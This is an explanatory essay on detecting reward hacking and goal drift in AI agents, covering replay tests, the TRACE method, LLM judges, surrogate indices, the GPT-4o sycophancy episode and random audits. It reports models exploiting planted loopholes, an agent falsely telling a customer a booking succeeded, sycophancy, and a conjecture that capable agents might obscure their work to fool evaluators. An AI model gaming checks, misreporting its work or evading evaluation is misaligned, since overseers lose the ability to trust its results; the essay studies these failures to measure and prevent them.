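Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how easily this can happen. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tool calls sometimes fail at random. They restored five copies of each state and let a fixed script continue, with no language model involved. The copies' hashes, short codes that in practice differ whenever the data differ, all matched. With the same random seed, the five copies also behaved identically in all 24 states. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed.

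The copies differed from the original run because the snapshot did not record the run's position in its sequence of "random" numbers. A computer usually draws these numbers from a long sequence that the seed determines. The original run had already used part of that sequence, but every copy started from the beginning. Comparing the copies with one another could not reveal the error because they all shared it. Saving the position removed every difference from the original run, as did rebuilding the state by repeating all the recorded steps.

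In a second environment, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database by copying back its file, but the program ignored the file and kept using a version in memory. The program gave no error message, and only a check of the restored contents revealed the problem.

In the experiment with random tool failures, the script retried failed calls until they worked, so the final grade never differed. Anyone checking only the grades would therefore have concluded that the replay was perfect. The fault was also harmless for anyone who cared only about the grade. A language model might respond to a failed call by trying something else, but the experiment did not test this.

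How exact a replay must be depends on the claim. An engineer comparing success rates only needs restored runs to succeed about as often as uninterrupted ones, but claiming that a particular ticket would have stayed open requires the restored run to match the original much more closely. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure and report the relevant kind of agreement, and they found that none of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Shah's, did so. Before it changes anything, ReplayRCA does check that every recorded observation recurs exactly.

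Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on someone else's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to one such model again with the same seed, none of the four replies they could compare matched the original. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its replies. Four replies is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason to measure how often replies match on the system being used instead of assuming they will.

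### Deleting one document

Replay can also test whether a score measures what it should. Search systems for AI agents usually rank documents by their relevance to the question, or by how much each one helps a reader who sees nothing else. But an agent that searches several times may need a document because it helps with a later search. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first finds a passage that doesn't mention the governor's party but does give her name, Linda Lingle, which the agent needs for its next search.

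Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from more than one article. For every document the agent read, they restored the step, deleted that document and let the agent continue. Their measure of causal usefulness combined the changes in the final answer, in how well the next search worked and in the number of searches. They also measured how much each document improved the answer of a model that saw only that document and the question.

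Across 23,322 observations, the two measures had a rank correlation of −0.026, which means almost no relationship. Replacing the second measure with standard search-engine scores gave a similar result (−0.016). If this holds more widely, a company that trains its search system on the usual scores could improve those scores without finding more of the documents its agent needs.

But the evidence for this is weaker than the sample size suggests. Only 3.3% of the documents improved the stand-alone answer, so the stand-alone measure had little chance to predict anything. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that 35.7% of documents were causally useful despite looking useless, but they point out that the share would be 35.6% if the two measures were unrelated, so this figure adds no evidence beyond the correlation.

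The study also reports no placebo deletions, in which plainly irrelevant documents are removed to help measure how much the answer varies when the agent's input changes in any way. On average, removing a document slightly improved the final answer, but individual effects varied widely in both directions. Some of that variation may be noise from changing the input at all, which would pull the correlation towards zero even if the usual scores were informative. The effects are probably not all noise, however. Names and other terms that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for terms found only in irrelevant documents, which fits the Lingle example.

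### Testing a run that scored well

Shah and Canale and Soulis start from a run that failed. A Goodhart case is harder to notice because the run scored well. The equivalent test is to remove the suspected shortcut, replay the run and check whether it still scores well.

Suppose a company tests three support agents on recorded billing tickets with simulated customers. The suspected shortcut is a ticket status that prevents customers from reopening a ticket. The company replays each agent 100 times with the status available and 100 times without it.

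| Agent | Closed, with status | Bill corrected, with status | Closed, without status | Bill corrected, without status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 95 | 10 | 92 | 90 |
| C | 95 | 93 | 94 | 93 |

Agent A depended on the shortcut, so its closures collapse when the shortcut is removed. Agent B could do the work but took the shortcut when it was available. Judged by closures alone, B looks almost the same as C, which did the work all along. A collapse is therefore good evidence that the score depended on the shortcut, but closures that stay high do not prove that the agent did the work in the original run. To tell B from C, the company has to check the bills or look up which status the agent used.

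The test would also help with METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on assumptions about how well the model would have done without cheating. Replaying the same tasks with the loopholes closed would measure this directly, if METR could find and close them all.

Removing something from an agent's environment can disrupt honest work as well as block a shortcut. A suitable placebo here removes a harmless status that the agent uses about as often as the suspect one. If closures fall equally in both cases, the shortcut doesn't explain the drop.

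In the closest published example, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In some mathematics problems, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem number. In others, the automatic checker accepted any negative number. The programming loopholes were a solution in the prompt and a checker that accepted any program containing the word "else".

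To decide whether a successful answer was a hack, they removed the model's advantage and checked whether it still succeeded. When the prompt had contained the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and ran the model again. This is stricter than deleting the hint, because a model that copies will copy the wrong answer. However, a wrong hint might also confuse a model that could have solved the problem alone. When the checker was faulty, they graded the same answer with a correct checker. This second test doesn't require a replay, so randomness in a new run can't affect the result.

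It works only when someone already has a correct checker. Without one, an engineer can stress-test the evaluator by keeping the agent's work fixed and altering a detail that shouldn't affect the score. For example, the support company could add "I have issued your refund" to a reply when the agent issued none. If a language model grades the replies and its score rises, it is rewarding the claim instead of the refund. This test reveals a flaw in the evaluator but doesn't show whether the agent exploits it. To find out, the company would have to check whether such false claims became more common during training.

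Another option is to create a task that an honest agent can't pass. Suppose the specification is for a function that adds two numbers, but the test passes only if the function returns 5 for 2 + 2. Any program that passes has broken the specification, so the pass rate is the hack rate and nobody has to judge individual answers. The instructions must state that the specification takes precedence, since an agent could otherwise reasonably treat the test as a correction. This rate probably overstates hacking in ordinary work, because honest success is impossible here and Roth and colleagues found that most models hacked more on harder versions of a game.

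All of these tests start from a suspected shortcut. Software that reads logs without intervening in the run can suggest where to look. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report detectors that caught 81.7% of the hacks in a set of expert-labelled training runs. About one in five of the detectors' flags was a false alarm.

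### How early the reward arrives

Replay can sometimes reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Wang and colleagues propose a method called TRACE, which relies on hacks usually taking less work than honest solutions. TRACE cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. It then calculates the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A model that earns full reward after the first 10% of its reasoning has an area of about 0.9, and one that needs the first 90% has an area of about 0.1.

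The method can work even when the written reasoning looks honest. In one case, a model got a wrong intermediate result in a geometry problem and appeared to correct itself at the end. But when Wang and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the model could already give the answer hidden in the prompt. Models trained with the faulty mathematics checker wrote normal-looking solutions and added a minus sign at the end, but they also gave negative answers when cut off early.

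Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They used the F1 score, which combines missed hacks and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on problems with the answer in the prompt, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger model scored about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1.

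They also tracked the scores during training, so the evidence covers drift as well as detection. The TRACE score rose sharply once a model began to exploit the hidden answers, and stayed flat in a model trained without them. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the original model changed similarly in both models, so neither measure could be used to tell whether a model was getting better at mathematics or copying more.

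TRACE can also help locate the loophole. Wang and colleagues sorted answers into two groups by their TRACE scores and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. It correctly pointed to the problem numbers. When the model that read the reasoning sorted the answers instead, the language model did not find them.

The method fails when honest work is also quick. A model that knows the answer immediately, or can guess it from a short list, gets its reward early without using a loophole. The method flags scores above the model's average before training, and that threshold will be too high if the model already hacked then. One small programming model stopped writing any reasoning, so there was no reasoning to cut short. The loopholes tested were also simpler than most real ones. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hack only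 after writing out their full reasoning, but they did not test this.

### Training on the difference

Engineers can also use replays to train an agent. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, do this with a 14-billion-parameter model that fixes software bugs. Ordinary training of this kind gives every step in a run the same credit, based on whether the final program passes its tests. Their method picks up to four steps where the model was unsure of its action, with a preference for steps that change files. It restores each one, makes the model choose a different action and lets it continue to the end. The credit for the original action is

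credit = R(original run) − R(replayed run)

where R is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it does not. An action gets +1 if the original run passed and the alternative failed, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both runs had the same result.

With equal training time on the same hardware, this method solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and ordinary training solved 36.7%. Finding better solutions explained only part of the gain. In a shorter comparison with equal compute, the credit formula reached 36.2%, a version that replayed steps and trained on the better run reached 34.4%, and ordinary training reached 33.3%. The advantage depends on replays using little compute, and it disappeared in a test where they used four times as much.

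Both terms in the formula are values of the measured outcome. Suppose the original run passed because the model wrote a test's expected answer directly into the program, and the replay failed because the model made an honest attempt. The formula then gives writing in the answer a score of +1. Ordinary training would also reward that run but spread the credit over all its steps, while this method can assign it to the step where the model cheated. This is an inference from the formula, but Li and colleagues warn that training on test results can exploit incomplete tests and that their method does not solve the problem. They recommend hardening the tests and checking the results by other means.

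The 5-point gain is also measured by passing tests, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass on this benchmark. It is unknown how much of the gain reflects better software. A company that trains its agent this way can still use replays to look for drift, but it needs to keep a separate set out of training and score it with an independent measure of the goal.

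## When does a counterfactual comparison miss the drift?

The support company can avoid the practical failures and still miss the drift. Suppose its log covers every action it wants to evaluate, its control group stays intact, and its replays match the original runs. Comparing closure rates with and without the agent then correctly measures the agent's effect on the closure rate, but the closure rate is only M.

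M always equals G plus the gap between them, M − G, and the same is true of the agent's effects:

effect on M = effect on G + effect on (M − G)

A comparison of M gives only the total effect, which is the change in problems solved plus the change in the gap between closures and solved problems. An effect of +18 points could be 18 + 0, where every extra closure is a solved problem, or −10 + 28, where fewer problems are solved and the gap grows much wider. The table shows both cases.

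| | Stayed closed, both worlds | Solved, first world | Solved, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the agent | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| With the agent | 80% | 78% | 50% |
| Effect | +18 points | +18 points | −10 points |

The agent could even send identical replies in both worlds. In the first, its instructions work and customers have no reason to write back. In the second, the instructions are out of date, and customers try them, fail and give up. The two logs then contain the same tickets, replies, propensities and closures, row by row. Every estimator uses only those rows, so it gives the same answer in both worlds, however many tickets the company collects.

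An assumption about the gap can narrow the range of possible effects. Suppose the company is sure that every solved ticket stays closed and that at most 25% of closed tickets are unsolved, with or without the agent. Then between 60% and 80% of the agent's tickets are solved, compared with 46.5% to 62% of the others, so the agent's effect on G is between −2 and +33.5 points. To be sure that the effect is positive, the company would have to know that fewer than 22.5% of the agent's closed tickets are unsolved. But training on M can raise that share, so the company can't rely on last year's figure.

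### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

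OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone before launch. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users also seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI went with the users' response despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

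Here M is users' immediate approval and G is something like answers that serve them well. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the A/B test measured approval incorrectly. But approval can rise because answers are better or because they are more flattering, and the test had no measure that could separate the two. It also relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had become a training signal, so that part of the test wasn't independent of the model's training.

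This reading is an inference from OpenAI's description. The company published no figures from the test, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not separate the effect of the thumbs signal from the effects of the other changes. The case is good evidence that a model can do well in a comparison and still have a serious fault, but weaker evidence about which change caused the fault.

The expert testers' judgments were the closest thing OpenAI had to an independent measure of G. They were right, but this was harder to see at the time, since a company that withheld every model that felt odd to somebody would also reject good ones. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give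 feedback before a release.

### Harm that arrives after the test

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first post about the problem, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A two-week test can't measure what happens in the third month, so researchers often try to predict it instead.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard method. An analyst has an experiment that recorded only short-term outcomes S, and older records that contain both S and the long-term outcome Y. The analyst uses the older records to estimate the average Y for people with given values of S and background characteristics X. This estimate is the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between the treatment and control groups.

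Suppose the support company cares about whether customers renew their contracts a year later. In its records, 90% of customers renewed if their ticket stayed closed and 70% if it did not. The agent raises closures from 62% to 80%, so the index predicts that renewals will rise from 82.4% to 86%.

The method requires three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random once the analyst accounts for X. S and X must contain everything about the treatment that helps to predict Y, a condition called surrogacy. The relationship between S and Y must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. In the example, surrogacy means that a customer with a closed ticket is equally likely to renew no matter who closed it. If the agent closed some tickets by discouraging replies, perhaps only 84% of its customers with closed tickets will renew. Renewals then fall to 81.2%, although the index predicted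 a rise.

The company can't discover this from the two datasets because, as Athey and colleagues note, surrogacy has no testable implications when one dataset lacks the long-term outcome and the other lacks the treatment. Adding more short-term outcomes makes the assumption more plausible, but the treatment may still affect the long-term outcome in ways that none of them capture. For example, smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings through skills that test scores don't measure.

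Surrogacy can fail even if the whole effect passes through S. Customers who like the company may be slower to complain and more likely to renew, so past records exaggerate how much a closed ticket contributes to renewal. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects. A change may raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

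The index can also work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a California job-training experiment with nine years of results. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside and predicted them from records in three other places. Six quarters of data were enough to come close to the true long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), once the first month of data was in, a surrogate index gave effect estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. A policy that directly optimised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the status quo.

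How often do short tests point the wrong way? Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them considered reversals rare. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But reversals were more common in some areas, including changes to the quality of content:

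| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality checks | About 0.4% more impressions after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

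A one-month test would have favoured removing Facebook's quality checks. The Netflix figure is only partly reassuring, because two months may also be too short for the harm to appear. These comparisons also track activity or similar measures. If people use a service more both this week and next year, the short test correctly predicted long-term activity, but activity may still be a poor measure of whether the service is good for them.

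Optimising for a surrogate makes it less reliable. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform that finds a correlation between engagement on day 7 and engagement on day 60. It then sends a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 rises because of the notification, which may have nothing to do with why people used to stay.

A platform could instead learn from past experiments how short-term effects relate to long-term ones, but noise can create a false relationship. If the users in one group happen to be more active, that group will score higher both this week and next year. Sigerson and colleagues note that the relationship appears even in placebo experiments, where analysts shuffle the group labels so that no true effect exists. One remedy is to split each experiment in two and compare the short-term effect in one half with the long-term effect in the other, so that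 the same noise can't affect both. The participants agreed that nothing fully replaces a well-run long experiment. Few platforms have run many of these, and teams usually stop obviously bad changes early, so evidence about long-term harm is especially scarce.

### Agents that change the baseline

A control group shows what would have happened without the agent only if the agent doesn't affect the control group. If it does, statisticians call the effect interference. Interference can mislead even a company that measures G perfectly.

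Suppose the support agent passes its difficult cases to the human staff, who also handle the control group. The extra work leaves the staff less time for everyone:

| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| All tickets, if the company had no agent | 60% |
| Agent's tickets | 58% |
| Control group, with overworked staff | 50% |

The comparison credits the agent with 8 points, but the agent has made its own customers 2 points worse off and the control group 10 points worse off than they would have been without it. If the company rewards the agent for the difference between the groups, the agent could raise its reward by passing on even more of the difficult cases. The company could separate the groups more thoroughly by giving each its own staff, or by switching the agent on and off in randomly chosen weeks. Both arrangements leave fewer independent units to compare, and staff may need time to recover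 after a bad week.

Shared training data can cause a similar problem. Sigerson and colleagues note that an algorithm that learns from both experimental and ordinary traffic keeps changing even if no engineer changes it. If the company retrains its comparison agent on logs from the live one, the comparison agent may learn the same behavior, and the difference between them will then understate the drift. Keeping the data separate avoids this, but the experiment may then behave differently from the system the company eventually launches.

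Customers can also adapt to the agent. Suppose a new version gives a $50 refund to anyone who threatens to cancel. In the old log, 50 of every 1,000 customers threatened to cancel, so the company expects refunds to cost $2,500 per 1,000 customers. Word spreads, 200 of every 1,000 now threaten to cancel, and refunds cost $10,000. The estimate from the old log applies only to customers as they behaved under the old policy. A randomised test may not reveal the change either, because customers in both groups read the same forums, so threats could rise equally in both.

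This is an example of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it was meant to predict. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites Perdomo and colleagues (2020) among work on how repeated retraining interacts with such changes. If D(π) is the behaviour of customers who have adapted to policy π, the company uses its log to estimate the new policy's value under D(old), but it will get the policy's value under D(new). Retraining on fresh data brings the model up to date, but customers may then adapt again.

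### Judges that pass failed runs

The decomposition of M suggests measuring G as well. Checking every run by hand is expensive, so companies often use a language model as the judge. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such a judge accepts failed work. The test used customer-service tasks from τ-bench, where software can check whether the agent left the database in the correct state. The judge saw the agent's actions, messages and tool results, but not this check.

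Qwen2.5-7B served as both agent and judge. One version of the judge used general written criteria. For a second version, the researchers repeatedly showed a model cases the judge had got wrong, along with the true results, and had it revise the criteria. A third version used the general criteria plus four labelled examples.

| Judge's instructions | Failed runs accepted, of 52 | Successful runs accepted, of 10 |
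|---|---|---|
| General criteria | 9 | 2 |
| General criteria and four examples | 17 | 3 |
| Revised criteria | 6 | 2 |

In one run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The judge with general criteria accepted the run, and the one with revised criteria rejected it. Quinn and colleagues say the revised judge made about half as many such mistakes, but the number fell from 9 to 6, which is a drop of a third. The two judges disagreed on only three runs, too few to rule out chance. On a set of shopping tasks, the judges were almost equal, accepting 23 and 22 of 47 failures.

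Both of these judges would be nearly useless for measuring a change in G. If a judge's error rates stay constant, then

change in judge's acceptance rate = change in G × (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

For the general criteria, the two shares are 20% and 17.3%. If the agent's true success rate fell by 20 points, the acceptance rate would fall by only about half a point under these criteria and by 1.7 points under the revised ones. These figures are based on only ten successful runs and a small model, so they are weak evidence about stronger judges, but the formula applies to any judge.

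If a judge's error rates change between versions of an agent, the agent can appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose two versions both succeed half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of the successes of each. It accepts 10% of the old version's failures but 30% of the new version's, because the new version has learned to report failed work more confidently. The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, although G hasn't changed. Quinn and colleagues link false acceptance to Goodhart's law, but they didn't train an agent against their judges, so their results don't measure drift.

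Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will make their own work harder to assess. They suggest this could begin without any strategy, because more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work. An agent could also spend part of its effort on weakening the evaluation. At low capability, working on the task is more rewarding. But the task offers diminishing returns, so the two uses of effort may become equally rewarding at some capability threshold. Agents above that threshold would divert effort to obscuring their work. Near the threshold, greater capability could leave the evaluator with worse results.

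They explicitly do not claim to have proved this. Their argument also assumes the evaluation system stays fixed while the agent improves, though a company can also use better models as judges. If the conjecture is right, the judge's error rate would rise mainly for the agent under optimisation, as in the example above, and the rise would appear as progress in the comparison.

Several judges can help if they make different mistakes. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, considers K independent checks, each with probability s of detecting a false claim of success. A false claim escapes only if every check misses it, so Su bounds the rate of gaming by

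(1 − s)^K

With s = 0.7 and K = 3, the bound is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If the three judges always fail together, the figure is 0.3, the same as for one judge. Intermediate cases are also much worse than 0.027. If a tenth of false claims get past all three judges and the judges otherwise err independently, about 11% get through in total. Three language models could easily share a blind spot, such as accepting a false claim because the closing message is polished.

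Su also assumes that the agent doesn't adapt to the checks. Training can push an agent towards the claims that its judges miss, in which case s falls and even 0.3 is no longer an upper limit. The bound also relies on penalties to deter false claims. Suppose they fail to deter an agent that solves 100 of 1,000 tickets, and it claims to have solved them all. Independent checks let through about 24 of the 900 false claims, or about 2.7%, but those 24 make up about a fifth of all the claims that the company accepts.

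An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so results from a test may not apply to its ordinary work.

### What a random audit costs and misses

The most direct way to address these problems is to audit randomly chosen tickets with an independent measure of G. In the two worlds with identical logs, an audit would soon show that the agent solves 78% of problems in one and 50% in the other. Detecting smaller differences would take a much larger sample.

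Suppose that 85% of closed tickets used to be truly solved, and the company wants to know if the share has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of audits in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%.

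| Fall in the share truly solved | Audits per group |
|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | About 250 |
| 85% to 80% | About 900 |
| 85% to 83% | About 5,300 |

At 15 minutes each, two groups of 900 audits take 450 hours. This is enough to detect a fall but not to tell whether the agent caused it. Testing whether the agent caused it also requires before-and-after figures from a control group, as in the earlier holdout example. That makes four groups of about 1,700 audits each, which take about 1,700 hours.

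A good automatic judge can reduce the number of audits the company needs. Landesberg and Narayan have the judge score every case and use the audits only to correct its average error, as in a doubly robust estimator. If the judge's scores explain half of the variation in G, the company needs roughly half as many audits. Quinn and colleagues' revised judge explained less than 1% of the variation, so it would save almost no audits.

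The company could also direct its audits towards likely offenders. Kim and colleagues study organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data, and propose a method for choosing which to audit on a fixed budget. Under their assumptions, the method achieves at least about 63% of the best possible result. Targeted audits find more gaming per hour, but they don't give the overall rate of gaming unless the company records each case's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

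A fall in the share of closed tickets that were solved isn't always bad for customers. If closures rise from 62% to 80% of all tickets while the share of closed tickets that were solved falls from 85% to 80%, the agent closes more unsolved tickets but also solves 64% of all tickets instead of 52.7%. The company should therefore audit a sample of all tickets, including those that customers reopened.

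An audit of the average can miss errors that cancel out. The agent's solve rate might rise 10 points on password problems and fall 10 points on billing problems, with no change overall. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the errors separately in ten bands of the judge's predicted score, but detecting a 5-point fall within each band would take about 900 audits per band in each group. Rare disasters are even harder to catch. If one ticket in 1,000 ends with the agent deleting a customer's account, a random sample of 900 has a 41% chance of containing no such ticket.

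Audits also have some of the earlier problems. An auditor who phones after a month won't learn about harm that appears after a year. If the control group's staff are overworked, even perfect audits of both groups will give a wrong estimate of the agent's effect. An auditor who reads the agent's summary instead of checking the customer's account can be fooled the same way a language model can. And if managers repeatedly choose the version with the best audit results, the audit becomes another target, even if the agent never sees the results.

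Finally, the customers who answer the audit's calls may differ from those who don't. Suppose that at first all customers are equally likely to answer, and the audit correctly estimates that 85% of closed tickets were solved. Six months later the true share is 80%, but many customers whose problems weren't solved have stopped taking the company's calls. If 60% of customers whose problems were solved answer and only 30% of the others do, the audit's estimate will rise to 89%.
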